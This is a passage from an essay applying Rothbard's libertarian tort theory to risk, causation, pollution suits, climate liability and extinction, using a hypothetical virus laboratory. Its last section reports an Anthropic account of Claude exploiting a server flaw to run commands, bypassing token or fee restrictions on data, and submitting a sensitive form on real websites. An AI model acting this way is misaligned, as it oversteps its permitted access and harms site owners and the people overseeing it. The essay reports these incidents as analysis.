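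That would leave the victims of carelessness with no claim, but in a footnote Kinsella and Tinsley call negligent acts "partially" intentional, which they use to explain why negligent people owe less than deliberate wrongdoers. The phrase is hard to apply to the worn seal, because the owner fully intends to save money and does not intend the leak at all. The danger the owner knows about can vary by degree, however, so a court looking for partial intention would probably end up measuring the risk the owner knowingly took.

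Both articles use an example from Reinach that shows the same gap. A man sends someone into a forest, hoping that lightning will kill him, and it does. Reinach would not hold the man liable, because he only hoped for the death. But if the man could calculate exactly which tree the lightning would strike, and sent the victim there, he would be a killer. Most real dangers fall between hope and certainty. Someone who knows that lightning strikes a tree in every second storm surely does wrong by sending a person there, but it is much less clear whether this is wrong if lightning strikes the tree in one storm out of a thousand. So a rule about fault also needs some limit on probability, at least when people know about a danger but do not want the harm.

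Hoppe's rule is sometimes stricter than Rothbard's. He imagines a husband who regularly puts what he thinks is poison in his wife's tea. The pharmacist has sold him something harmless by mistake, and the wife dies in an unrelated car crash without learning of the plot. Hoppe would let her heirs sue, because he thinks a failed attempt to kill is still aggression. The same reasoning could explain why someone who deliberately plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person commits a wrong even if the chamber is empty.

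Mortellaro (2009), in *Causation and Responsibility*, welcomes the requirement of fault but rejects liability for failed attempts. The wife has lost nothing, so her husband has nothing to restore. He would owe nothing even under the rule, favored by some libertarians, that criminals pay double. Mortellaro compares him to a thief who means to steal a million-dollar painting but takes a ten-dollar copy by mistake. The thief should answer for stealing a ten-dollar object. Mortellaro seems right about how much the husband owes, but that does not settle whether someone who saw him stirring the tea could rightly have stopped him, since people may stop a thief at the door even if the painting turns out to be a copy.

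Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's argument for natural rights and proposes a right not to have risks imposed on one negligently, recklessly or intentionally. Under this rule, the owner wrongs the residents by running the laboratory with a worn seal, whether or not the virus escapes, and a court could order a new seal before anyone died. This seems the most promising of the fault-based rules, because it gives people some protection in advance without treating every risk as a wrong. Its weakness is that some activities remain very dangerous however carefully people carry them out. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000 with every precaution in place, someone must still decide whether opening the laboratory in a town was itself negligent.

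### Martians and the end of the world

All these rules become harder to apply if the virus could kill everyone on Earth. Block (2010) considered a catastrophe of that size in *Is There an “Anomalous” Section of the Laffer Curve?*, though he stipulated that it was certain to happen. His example starts from the idea that when taxes are high enough, cutting the rate raises government revenue. He supposed that the United States would spend the extra revenue on attacking Mars, and that the all-powerful Martians would respond by blowing up the Earth. A libertarian who regards taxation as theft should support the tax cut, but it would kill everyone.

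Block did not want to accept that result, so he proposed that libertarianism is a theory of punishment. It specifies what should happen to people who violate the non-aggression principle, rather than forbidding them ever to violate it. Block would give the people who blocked the tax cut a ticker-tape parade for saving the world, then punish them to the full extent of the law for helping to rob the taxpayers. He thought the theory also resolved a dilemma in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. An officer needs change for a call that could prevent a nuclear war and tells an armed soldier to shoot open a Coke machine, but the soldier hesitates because the machine is private property. On Block's theory, the soldier should shoot and then pay for the machine.

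For Block, people who broke into the laboratory to destroy a virus that would certainly kill everyone would likewise be both heroes and criminals. He praises their act but insists that they receive the full penalty. Rothbard takes almost the reverse view of emergencies, holding that such people do wrong but that a court may be lenient with them.

The theory also has the odd consequence that libertarians, as libertarians, tell a would-be murderer that they will punish him if he kills but don't care whether he does. Block accepted this and added that people can still condemn murder on moral grounds. But that makes the theory less useful to the people deciding whether to break in, because it covers only what they will owe. They need some other moral view to decide whether they ought to do it.

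Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Block would approve of violating the principle if the consequences were "great enough in terms of rights violations". If there is a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance that the virus will kill all eight billion people on Earth, the average toll is eight million deaths a year, but in any given year most likely nobody will die. Block can't say whether that is great enough without either setting a limit on probability or averaging over the possible outcomes.

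He also described a case that defeats the theory, in which the Martians announce that they will destroy the Earth after all if anyone punishes the people who saved it. Block admitted that he could not then both save the world and keep his principle, and he wrote in a footnote that he would tell the Martians to "go take a hike".

On Econlib, Caplan called the theory a "weird epicycle", after the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to make a failing model fit. He argued that every absolute moral theory faces devastating counterexamples, apart from trivial ones such as "Always do the right thing", and that Block should treat libertarianism as only a presumption. Block replied that people can override a presumption. *Risking Aggression*, a reply to Block's paper, argued that the ordinary non-aggression principle could handle his cases without a new theory.

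Block's reply describes the purpose of a presumption. He had already agreed that people should violate the principle to save the Earth, so he differs from Caplan mainly in wanting to punish whoever does so. Caplan's view also has a drawback, because someone has to judge when the reasons for using force are strong enough. A town that followed his view could close the laboratory that might kill everyone and punish nobody for doing so. But for the laboratory that might kill ten people, the residents would still have to decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance justified overriding the owner's rights.

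## Proving who caused the harm

If the town leaves the laboratory open and the virus escapes, the families of the dead can sue whoever let it out. They would have a fair chance of winning, because a rare virus can have come from very few places. People whose illness has many possible causes have a much weaker case. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard insisted on strict proof of what he called the "A hit B" variety, beyond a reasonable doubt.

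### Epstein's theory of causation

Rothbard took this idea of causation from Richard Epstein's 1973 article *A Theory of Strict Liability*. Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Rothbard complained that this test "virtually blames everyone and no one". If a driver runs over a pedestrian, for example, the test also counts the friend who invited the pedestrian to lunch as a cause. Judges therefore pick out some causes as "proximate", and Epstein thought this left them free to follow their own views of social policy. He proposed asking what happened rather than what would have happened otherwise.

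*Causation and Justice* (Kelley, 1978) lists the four patterns that Epstein recognised: A hit B, A frightened B, A compelled B to hit C, and A created a dangerous condition that resulted in harm to B. Rothbard gave versions of the first three as examples and did not mention dangerous conditions. But he needed that pattern too, because he held that a builder is liable if a new building collapses on its buyer, and such a builder has not hit, frightened or compelled anybody.

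Kelley's main objection is that nobody can see causation. People see A hit B and then see B's nose bleed. Saying that the blow caused the bleeding means saying what would have happened without it, which is the question Epstein wanted to avoid. "A hit B" describes only what A did, not whether it caused the bleeding. Nobody notices this omission with a punch, because the nose was not about to bleed anyway. In cancer cases, the two sides usually disagree about causation. Even if a factory's chemical certainly entered a patient's lungs, the patient might have fallen ill without it.

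Epstein's later article *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law* answered other critics by arguing that a rigorous idea of causation is logically possible and workable in practice. That idea works well for collisions and gunshots.

### Why 51 percent is not enough

The law ordinarily requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt only in criminal cases, because criminal penalties are heavier. Rothbard objected that a court uses force against every defendant who loses, whether it orders prison or damages. He quoted Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century libertarian lawyer, who opposed destroying anyone's life, liberty or property "on a mere balancing of probabilities".

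His remark that a 51 percent case is hardly better than chance is misleading. A court that picked a culprit at random from a town of 10,000 people would be right once in 10,000 tries, so evidence that makes one person's guilt 51 percent likely is far better than chance. But a court relying on such evidence would still be wrong almost half the time.

Rothbard knew his standard of proof would make pollution suits hard to win. Paul Downing, a writer on air quality, had called it "almost always an impossible task" to prove that one emitter rather than another did the damage. Rothbard replied that if this was true, "we must assent uncomplainingly". Plaintiffs in radiation cases were losing because doctors knew too little about its effects, and Rothbard thought this ignorance made it even more important to protect defendants.

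### The arithmetic of a diffuse harm

Rothbard used smoking as an example of weak evidence. Smokers get lung cancer more often than other people, but many smokers never get it and many people who get it have never smoked. He concluded that other variables must be involved, and that a wife with lung cancer could not win a suit against her husband based on such figures. He used Katz's remarks on emphysema to make the same point about polluted air.

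Smokers who never get lung cancer and nonsmokers who do are weaker evidence against causation than Rothbard thought. Bullets kill people, even though many people survive being shot and most people who die have not been shot. Rothbard's argument about individual cases is stronger, because even if everyone agrees that smoking causes lung cancer, the rates alone cannot show which people's cancers it caused.

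Suppose 100 people in a town get a certain cancer each year. A factory then opens, and its odourless emissions raise the number to 125. If the emissions add new cases without hastening the others, the factory has given 25 people cancer, but no doctor can tell which 25. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, each has a 20 percent chance (25 in 125) of being one of them. All 125 would lose if they sued, in an ordinary civil court as well as in Rothbard's.

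The chance that the factory caused a given patient's cancer is the number of cases it added divided by the total. That chance is above 50 percent only if the factory more than doubled the number of cancers.

| Added cases | Total cases | Chance that the factory caused a given patient's cancer | Ordinary civil court | Rothbard's court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 20% | Every patient loses | Every patient loses |
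| 150 | 250 | 60% | Every patient can win | Every patient loses |
| 1,900 | 2,000 | 95% | Every patient can win | Every patient loses without further proof |

Rothbard did not say what percentage counts as beyond a reasonable doubt. If it is 95 percent, the cancer rate must rise twentyfold before any patient can win a lawsuit. Even then, Rothbard would not have accepted the figures as proof, because he wanted strict proof and "not mere probability or statistical correlation". The patients would need evidence about their own bodies, such as a mark that only this chemical leaves in a tumour.

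The result also depends on how common the disease was before the factory opened. If the same emissions caused 25 cases of a cancer that otherwise affects one person a year, the chance that the factory caused any given patient's cancer would be 25 in 26, or about 96 percent. Patients could then sue far more easily, even though the factory would have injured the same number of people.

Ritter and Block (2023), in *Addressing Air Pollution Through Property Rights and Nuisance Law*, repeat Rothbard's standard but seem to relax it. They would hold a polluter at fault for putting a chemical into someone's air above a level at which it has "statistically significant damaging effects" on health. They also want private courts with specialist judges, who would be harder to confuse than a jury. In the town, the rise to 125 would probably count as significant, because if the average were still 100 and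 cases arose independently, chance would produce 125 or more only about once a century.

This would help the patients, but it changes what they have to prove. A study can show that the emissions are dangerous above some level without showing that they made a particular person ill. If breathing more than that level is enough for a claim, healthy residents have one too, because the wrong is then the risk itself rather than the illness.

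### Several polluters

Pollution often comes from many places at once. Rothbard would let a plaintiff force several defendants into one suit only if they had acted together. He quoted an old rule that if one member of a gang beats a victim, another imprisons him and a third steals his silver buttons, each is liable for everything. Otherwise, Rothbard argued, criminals could each owe less by recruiting more accomplices.

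Factories that pollute the same air usually do not act together, so Rothbard would have held each one separately liable, and only for its own share of the damage. The plaintiff must prove that share, which is partly why Rothbard expected pollution suits to achieve so little. He disagreed with lawyers who wanted the factories to work out the shares among themselves.

Each polluter's share of the harm may be unclear even when everyone knows the facts. Suppose a river can absorb 100 tonnes of waste a year before its fish die, and five factories each release 25 tonnes. The fish die, but closing any one factory would have saved them, so by the usual test each factory caused the whole loss. If a sixth factory opens and releases the same amount, closing any one of the six would not save the fish, so by the same test none of them caused the loss. This supports Epstein's complaint about the usual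 test. But "A hit B" does not divide the damage either, and a court would probably split it by tonnage.

### Paying by market share or by probability

American courts have sometimes let a plaintiff win without proving which defendant caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court held both liable unless one could prove he hadn't caused the injury.

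In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case before the Supreme Court of California, Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a malignant tumour because her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and Sindell could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. Only five companies were before the court, so it was quite possible that none of them had made the pills.

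The judges decided that Sindell could go ahead if she sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company would pay a part of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after she was born.

Under this rule, a company can pay a fair total even though nearly all its payments go to people it did not injure. Suppose that DES injured 1,000 women, each with damages of $1 million, and that one company made a tenth of the pills. The company would pay each woman $100,000, or $100 million altogether. If everyone knew whose pills each woman had taken, it would instead pay $1 million to each of about 100 women, again about $100 million.

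In his dissent, Justice Richardson objected that a company might have to pay when it was "much more likely than not that it played no role whatever". He also complained that the majority had not said how large a share was substantial. The Supreme Court of California later had to consider whether 10 percent of national sales counted as substantial. Rothbard's theory supports Richardson, because the company in the example has injured only one in ten of the women it must pay.

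Dividing liability by market share would not help in the town with the factory, because no company caused the 100 cancers that would have happened anyway. A court could instead make the factory pay each patient's damages multiplied by the chance that it caused the illness. With damages of $1 million per patient, the rules compare as follows.

| | 25 added cases | 150 added cases |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the factory did | $25 million | $150 million |
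| It pays under the ordinary civil standard | Nothing | $250 million |
| It pays under Rothbard's standard | Nothing | Nothing |
| It pays in proportion to probability | $25 million ($200,000 to each of 125 patients) | $150 million ($600,000 to each of 250 patients) |

Only proportional payment makes the factory bear the cost of what it did. Under the ordinary standard, the factory pays nothing until cancers double, then pays for every patient, including the 100 it never harmed. But proportional payment gives almost nobody the right amount. In the smaller case, 25 victims get a fifth of what the factory owes them, and 100 other people get money it does not owe them. An economist interested in deterrence might accept that, but Rothbard would have objected strongly, because he thought of damages as what one person owes another.

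### Chevron and Mrs. Jones

A Mises Institute essay applies Rothbard's article to climate change using the example of Mrs. Jones, an old lady in Fort Lauderdale who sues Chevron over a garden ruined by tidal flooding. If Chevron caused 3.5 percent of the effect, the author would have it pay 3.5 percent of the damages. The author concedes that nobody can yet prove Chevron's part beyond a reasonable doubt, but hopes that strict courts would push scientists to find the proof.

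Dividing the damages this way follows Rothbard's rule for separate polluters. But much of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil comes from customers' engines, and Rothbard held that the guilty polluter is the car's owner, not its manufacturer. For all the manufacturer knows, he wrote, the owner might only want to contemplate the car's beauty. A company that sells petrol could make a similar argument, so Chevron would be liable only for emissions from its own wells and refineries. Rothbard also denied that a corporation can act at all, so Mrs. Jones would have to find the individuals responsible.

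Even for those emissions, causing 3.5 percent of the warming does not necessarily mean causing 3.5 percent of the flood. The tide may have come over the sea wall only because of Chevron's contribution, or it may have been high enough to do so anyway.

In *Greenhouse defects*, Rothbard (1989) dismissed such worries, asking, "So what if the temperature of the earth goes up, or goes down"? He also asked why one temperature should be better than another. Mrs. Jones does not need an answer to that, because her complaint is that water crossed her boundary.

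Research has since made it easier to connect a company with a loss. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, traced economic damage to individual producers' emissions. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) explains that Callahan and Mankin simulated the actual world and a world without a given company's emissions, thousands of times for each region, and compared the heat. Axios' *New science on climate harms could boost litigation* (2025) puts the heat-related losses for 111 producers at $28 trillion from 1991 to 2020. Callahan and Mankin found that Chevron's emissions very likely caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion of such losses.

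"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability" concludes that this case is "closed". That may be nearly right for an ordinary court, at least about heat, but it does not follow for Rothbard's. Comparing the world with and without Chevron is the "but for" test that Epstein rejected. The figures also include emissions from fuel that customers burned, and they measure economic losses, whereas Rothbard protected the physical condition of people's property and not its value. Crops killed by the heat would be the right kind of injury, but a shop's loss of customers would not.

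A court could deal with the wide range by awarding only the lowest figure, but that figure is a worldwide total, and a plaintiff has to prove their own loss. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* (2025) notes that the framework covers only extreme heat, so it would not help Mrs. Jones.

Plaintiffs have rarely succeeded even under ordinary rules. In an article on another 2025 study, which linked heat waves to 180 large emitters, Time counted more than 80 cases in a decade that sought payment for climate damage. According to Insurance Journal, only a small fraction of climate suits worldwide had succeeded by May 2025, and none of those had led to liability damages. Epstein was also skeptical of such suits. The Hoover Institution introduced *Climate Change, The Law, And Economics*, his 2018 podcast on suits by several American cities, by saying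 that suing oil companies "isn't a serious way to address climate change".

Dawson (2026), in *A Rothbardian Approach to Climate Change*, uses the standard of proof to argue against climate policy. Dawson agrees that farmers deserve redress if fossil fuel users cause the sea to flood their land, but argues that climate models are too uncertain, and the sun's influence too poorly understood, to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that fossil fuel users are responsible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has concluded that human activities "unequivocally" caused global warming. Its best estimate is that humans had caused 1.07°C of warming by the 2010s, and it estimates that the sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by no more than 0.1°C either way. Dawson thinks the IPCC reached its consensus by leaving out dissenters,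 and proposes suing it for giving policymakers unreliable advice.

That suit would fail Rothbard's test more clearly than Mrs. Jones's. Publishing a report does not invade anyone's property, and Rothbard wanted to abolish even libel law because words are not invasions. Dawson also proposes a class action, a form of suit Rothbard mostly opposed. Dawson's objection to laws that require net-zero emissions by 2050 fits Rothbard's doctrine better, since governments enforce those laws against people no court has found to be aggressors.

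### Two kinds of mistake

Rothbard thought it "far better to let an aggressive act slip through" than to use force against the innocent. A court that makes a factory pay for a cancer it didn't cause commits aggression itself. If the court wrongly denies the plaintiff compensation, the plaintiff is no worse off than before, and someone other than the court caused the cancer. Rothbard compared judges to doctors, whose first duty is to do no harm.

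This is a serious argument for anyone who believes that people are responsible for what they do rather than for what they fail to prevent. It also protects unpopular companies from juries that want to hold someone liable.

But if the factory caused a patient's cancer, it violated that patient's rights and committed aggression on Rothbard's own theory. The court is somewhat involved too, because if the patient broke into the factory and took compensation, it would make the patient return the money unless the patient could prove the debt. Rothbard cited a legal textbook for the view that the burden of proof belongs on whoever wants to change the present state of affairs, but in this dispute the factory changed things first.

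Rothbard did not demand proof beyond all doubt, so he accepted some wrongful judgments against defendants so that some victims could win. A standard of proof implies how much worse a wrongful award is than a wrongful refusal. When a court is 95 percent sure that the defendant caused the harm, refusing an award is 19 times as likely to be a mistake as granting one. Setting the standard at 95 percent therefore treats a wrongful award as 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, while a 50 percent standard treats them as equally bad. Rothbard explained why a wrongful award is worse, but not why it should be so many times worse.

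The presumption of innocence is also less persuasive when the only doubt is about which people a defendant has injured. A murder defendant may have hurt nobody, but the factory has certainly injured somebody once scientists have established that its chemical causes cancer and caused the rise in cases in the town. Rothbard could reply that the factory owes compensation only to the patients it injured, and that paying others would leave those patients uncompensated.

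Rothbard's own rules may offer a way round this. He let plaintiffs join together voluntarily, and he let victims transfer their claims to other people, their "assigns". If all 250 patients in the worse case assigned their claims to a common fund, the fund would own every valid claim, and nobody would need to know which patients they came from. If cases arise independently and average 100 a year without the factory, they would reach 130 by chance only about once in 400 years. A court that had good evidence about the chemical, and had ruled out other causes of the rise, could therefore be almost certain that the factory caused at least 120 of the 250 cancers. It could award damages for 120, and the patients could divide the money as they had agreed.

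The factory would pay for fewer people than the 150 it had probably injured. Rothbard's ban on statistical proof might still rule out the fund, because the figure of 120 comes from statistics. But he wanted the ban to protect defendants who had injured nobody, and this factory has injured people.

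## Who may sue, and harms that leave no plaintiff

Such a fund could sue only because every patient had assigned their claim to it. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard limited standing, the right to bring a particular case to court, to victims, their heirs and anyone to whom they had assigned their claims.

### No suits on behalf of society

This rule would abolish public prosecutors. Rothbard thought that a crime wrongs a particular person, never "society" or "the state", so a district attorney should not press charges against the victim's wishes. He compared victims to creditors, who may forgive a debt. A pacifist may forgive a mugger, and other victims may drop a case in return for payment. Rothbard would still let courts in tort cases impose punishments such as imprisonment.

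J. Charles King, a philosopher at Pomona College, objected that a "Mad Bomber" who blew up only pacifists' homes would then go unpunished. In a reply that Mises Daily republished as *King on Punishment*, Rothbard accepted this. Other people could not punish the bomber until he attacked their own houses, but they could boycott and watch him, and private street owners could throw him out of the neighbourhood. Rothbard also suggested that if a victim chooses not to prosecute, perhaps nobody has violated any rights. If Jones steals $10,000 from Smith and Smith forgives him, Smith has in effect given Jones the money.

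That suggestion goes too far, because Smith can forgive Jones only if Jones has wronged him. It also matters why a victim does not sue, since a dead victim, unlike a pacifist, never chose to forgo a lawsuit.

### The Los Angeles suit

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, and the result can bind everyone in it. Rothbard objected to binding people who had not agreed to sue and might never have heard of the case. He complained that since 1966, American federal rules had bound every member of the group who did not ask to be left out. He gave the example of fifty Los Angeles residents suing over pollution on behalf of all the city's citizens, which he would forbid.

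Roger Diamond had tried to do this alone, suing 293 corporations and municipalities on behalf of all 7,119,184 residents of Los Angeles County. He sought billions of dollars and a permanent ban on discharging pollutants into the county's air. The trial court dismissed the suit, and in 1971 Judge Files, in *Diamond v. General Motors Corp*, upheld the dismissal for a California appeal court. Whether pollution had injured a resident depended on that person's health, job and address, and the court would have had to decide the question for every pairing of resident and defendant, more than two billion in all.

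Rothbard cited the dismissal with approval, but the court's reasons only partly support him. Files also thought judges should not take over the work of the agencies that legislatures had set up to control pollution, but Rothbard wanted to abolish those agencies. The court left residents free to sue individually and noted that such suits sometimes succeed, citing awards of $9,541 for damage to a home and shop and $30,000 to a married couple. But in both cases the plaintiffs had sued a single company, whereas someone made ill by Los Angeles smog would have to work out which of the 293 defendants had caused the illness.

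Rothbard had good reason to doubt that everyone in a city wants the same thing. Environmental Law Reporter's *Chicago, City of v. General Motors Corp* (1971) summarises another case, in which a federal court would not let Chicago sue car makers over exhaust on behalf of all its residents. Some residents, such as car dealers and filling station owners, would have lost business if the city had won. Smaller groups have had more success. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) printed a Michigan opinion that let a group seek damages from four alleged polluters, partly because the group was small enough to notify and manage at trial.

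If pollution does each person only a little harm, nobody has much reason to pay for a lawsuit alone. A class action lets them sue together, though it can be unfair to people who never chose the lawyer who lost their case. Lewin (1982), in *Pollution Externalities*, noted that Rothbard himself had proposed in *For a New Liberty* that class actions be used as a remedy for air pollution. Lewin, an economist who preferred strict liability to weighing social costs, reluctantly concluded that public regulation of car exhaust "seems inevitable".

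Rothbard preferred voluntary cooperation. After a company withdrew the drug MER/29 from sale in 1962, about 1,500 people sued it. The company stopped them from combining their suits, so most of their lawyers set up a central committee to coordinate the work and shared its costs. Lawyers who took part usually did better than those who did not. This arrangement is a good model for people who already know that a drug has injured them and have enough at stake to hire a lawyer.

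### Builders whose buildings stand

Rothbard rejected safety regulations too, because they restrict people who have not injured anyone. His example was building codes, which impose costly rules and inspections even on builders whose buildings have not collapsed. He added that when a building that passed inspection does collapse, courts often excuse the builder, so the code can leave victims worse off.

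A legislature could deal with that last problem by making builders fully liable even if their buildings had passed inspection. Rothbard would still have opposed the code, because he thought a lawsuit after a collapse should replace inspections before it. That works only if someone survives to sue and the builder can pay.

Regulation can also protect people who would never manage to sue. Lents and Kelly (1993), in *Clearing the Air in Los Angeles*, reported that the city's air had improved in recent decades, although the number of vehicles had risen from 2.3 million to 10.6 million since the 1950s. Both worked for the regional pollution agency, and cleaner air does not by itself prove that the agency was responsible. But it is hard to see how private lawsuits could have achieved the same improvement, since residents would have had to prove what each driver's exhaust had done to them.

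### Who must answer for the harm

Ordinary law often makes employers pay for their employees' torts, even if they had forbidden the act. In 1862, an English court held a bus company liable for a driver's conduct although the company had ordered him not to obstruct other vehicles. Rothbard thought this rule, called vicarious liability, belonged to the days when masters answered for their serfs and slaves, and that its only real purpose was to get money from whoever had the most. Epstein defended it, arguing that employers who gain from their workers' activities should also bear the losses. Rothbard replied that workers gain too, through their wages.

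Suppose a technician at the vaccine laboratory forgets to seal a door, and the virus escapes and kills ten residents. Under Rothbard's rule, the families could sue the technician but not the company. If a manager had told the technician to leave the door unsealed, the families could sue the manager too. But managers could avoid liability by giving careful written orders while setting a schedule that nobody could meet safely.

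Rothbard also wanted to bring back privity, a nineteenth-century rule that let the buyer of a faulty product sue only the seller. Someone whose new watch did not work would sue the shop, which could then sue the wholesaler, and so on back to the manufacturer. He used the same rule to argue that a car's owner, not its manufacturer, is responsible for its exhaust. This is an odd use of privity, because the rule concerns people who have made a contract, and someone who breathes exhaust usually has no contract with the owner or the manufacturer. Rothbard's better argument is that the manufacturer does not emit the exhaust.

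Rothbard held private road owners liable for drivers' exhaust, even though the owners do not emit it. In a footnote, he also held people responsible for their domesticated animals, such as a dog that howls under a neighbour's window or cattle that wander into a neighbour's fields. But he agreed with the courts that landowners owe nothing for natural hazards on their land, including falling rocks and native animals.

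| Source of the harm | Who must pay | Who need not pay |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | The employee, and anyone who ordered the act | The employer, if it did not order the act |
| Car exhaust | The car's owner, or the owner of a private road | The manufacturer |
| A dog or a cow | Its owner | |
| A native wild animal or a falling rock | Nobody | The landowner |

A dog's owner may have done no more to cause the harm than an employer has. One possible reason for treating them differently is that employees can make their own decisions and answer for them in court, and a dog cannot. That does not explain the rule for roads, because drivers can answer for their own exhaust. Rothbard might say that the road owner is liable because the exhaust comes from the owner's land. But the virus also came from the company's land, and he would not make the company pay for the technician's mistake. He recommended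 suing road owners as "much more feasible", though he had rejected convenience as a reason for suing employers.

### When nobody can sue

Rothbard's rules on parties lead to a serious objection to replacing regulation with lawsuits:

1. Unless someone has begun an overt act, the law may protect people only by letting them sue after an invasion.
2. Only the victims, their heirs and their assigns may sue.
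3. Some invasions leave none of these people able to sue successfully.
4. People who face such an invasion therefore have a right that the law cannot protect in advance or enforce afterwards.

If the virus kills ten residents, ten families can sue, but if it also kills all their relatives, the harm is much greater and, perversely, there may be no one left to bring a suit.

Rothbard anticipated part of this problem. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* that Mises Daily republished as *Punishment and Proportionality*, he worried that a murder victim's heirs might not pursue the killer or might accept payment too readily. He suggested that people state in their wills how they want their murderers punished. They could also name a crime insurance company as the prosecutor, which would protect people who made such a will but had no heirs. If a virus killed everyone in a remote valley, an insurer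 elsewhere could still bring the claims of those who had named it.

People who die with neither heirs nor a will are harder to protect. Rothbard said that a victim's friend could punish a murderer personally, but the friend would be guilty of murder if the evidence was too weak to convict the person killed. He also said that a thief cannot keep stolen property, such as a watch, even when nobody can find the owner or the owner's heirs. The watch becomes unowned, and the first person to take it and use it becomes its owner. If claims for damages worked the same way, a stranger could take up a dead person's case and keep the award. This would go beyond Rothbard's rule on standing, but it would prevent killers from escaping liability because their victims had no family.

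A victim may also die without learning that someone caused the illness. If a researcher discovers that a factory has leaked an odourless carcinogen for years, the researcher can tell the survivors and the heirs of the dead. If none of them sues, Rothbard would not let the researcher or a public prosecutor do so. A limit on emissions, by contrast, can protect people even if nobody connects a particular illness with the factory. Lewin quotes Mishan's complaint that assuming a new pollutant is harmless until the evidence arrives amounts to a rule of "When in doubt, continue to pollute."

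The victims whom nobody can tell apart from other patients are in a better position, because they know they are ill and can at least pool their claims.

Other victims can prove their case but cannot collect because the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay. Rothbard's solution for thieves was to make them work until they had repaid their victims. This could be enough for a theft of $15,000. But under the same rule, the technician, who owed each of the ten families $5 million, would need a thousand years to repay the full $50 million at $50,000 a year. The company might have the money, but Rothbard's ban on vicarious liability would prevent the families from suing it.

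### People not yet born

Suppose a company buries drums of poison that will start to leak in 150 years. The people the poison will injure cannot sue today or assign their claims to anyone who can. Someone could offer to act for them, but Rothbard rejected class actions because they bind people who have not agreed to sue.

A girl whom the poison injures in 150 years would have a right to sue once she is born, because the poison would have invaded her body, which she owns. Rothbard's theory does not seem to require that the victim was alive when the defendant acted. But the people who buried the drums would be long dead. Rothbard would let her take back a stolen family watch from the thief's descendants, but the polluters' descendants would have nothing of hers to return.

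It is harder to say whether future people have any rights now. Rothbard derived rights from ownership, and people who do not exist own neither a body nor anything else. Even once they exist, their rights to clean air may be weak, because an older factory may already have an easement for its smoke.

A further difficulty is that what people do today affects who will be born. If the company's factory brings new workers to a town, some of them will meet and have children who would not otherwise have existed. The injured girl may be descended from one of these couples. If so, she would never have been born without the factory, and it is hard to say that the company has made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It is less of a problem for Rothbard than for those who define harm as making a person worse off, because his test is whether something has invaded her body. But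 that test does not help him explain how she could have a right today.

If the virus killed everyone, many people who would otherwise have been born would never exist. Rothbard's theory gives no reason to say that anyone violated their rights, because they would never own a body for the virus to invade.

### Extinction

The eight billion people now alive do have rights, however, and killing them with the virus would violate those rights. Rothbard could call this the greatest aggression in history, but no one would survive to sue.

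One reply is that a right can exist without a remedy. Rothbard argued in *King on Punishment* that someone can believe in rights without believing in punishment, and gave the example of Robert LeFevre, a libertarian who would leave aggressors to society's moral condemnation. So the doctrine is not contradictory. But Rothbard himself wanted the law to enforce rights, and he opposed building codes because people could sue after a collapse. After extinction, nobody could sue the laboratory's owner or even condemn what had happened.

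Assigning claims to an insurer in advance would not help, because the insurer's staff and the judges would be dead too. The insurer also could not sue before the virus escaped, because a victim has no claim to assign until there is an overt act or an invasion.

Rothbard's most important reply is that justice comes before usefulness. When critics said that his rules would make it hard to sue over car exhaust, he answered that "utilitarian considerations must always be subordinate to the requirements of justice." That is a good answer to the argument that closing the laboratory would save more lives, but not to the objection that his law fails to protect the rights of the people who might die. He could still say that closing the laboratory before an overt act would violate the owner's rights, and that nobody may do that even to protect billions of others. This position is consistent, but it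 depends on his claim that imposing a risk wrongs no one, which is hard to accept in a case like Russian roulette.

His theory does allow some protection in advance. If someone begins to release the virus deliberately, anyone may help stop the release. Before then, suppliers can refuse to deal with the laboratory, and the owners of nearby roads can bar its staff and deliveries, as street owners could expel the Mad Bomber. These refusals do not require a plaintiff and could prevent an accident. But people would have to know about the danger and act together, and one supplier or road owner who wanted the laboratory's business could undermine the effort.

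The laboratory's owner would also have a strong reason to be careful, since the virus would kill the owner along with everyone else. But some people would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying each year in return for a fortune. Such an owner would weigh the fortune only against the risk to their own life, and nothing in Rothbard's law would make them consider the risk to the other eight billion people.

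## What the doctrine permits AI developers to do

Rothbard died in 1995 and wrote nothing about companies that build AI systems, so any verdict on them has to be inferred from his principles. Some of these companies are in much the same position as the laboratory's owner, because they continue to build the technology even though their own executives have warned that it could destroy civilization.

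For a court, Rothbard's doctrine comes down to five questions:

1. Has anything physically crossed the boundary of someone's body or property, and either interfered with its use or provably done harm?
2. If not, has someone begun an overt act that threatens such an invasion?
3. Can the plaintiff prove the cause beyond a reasonable doubt?
4. Is the plaintiff a living victim, or the heir or assign of a victim?
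5. Is the defendant the person who did it or ordered it?

The plaintiff needs a yes to question 1 or question 2, and to every later question. The homestead easement hardly matters for software, because nobody could have been entering a computer before someone owned it.

### Agents on other people's computers

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as filling in web forms or running programs, rather than only answering questions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world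 impact".

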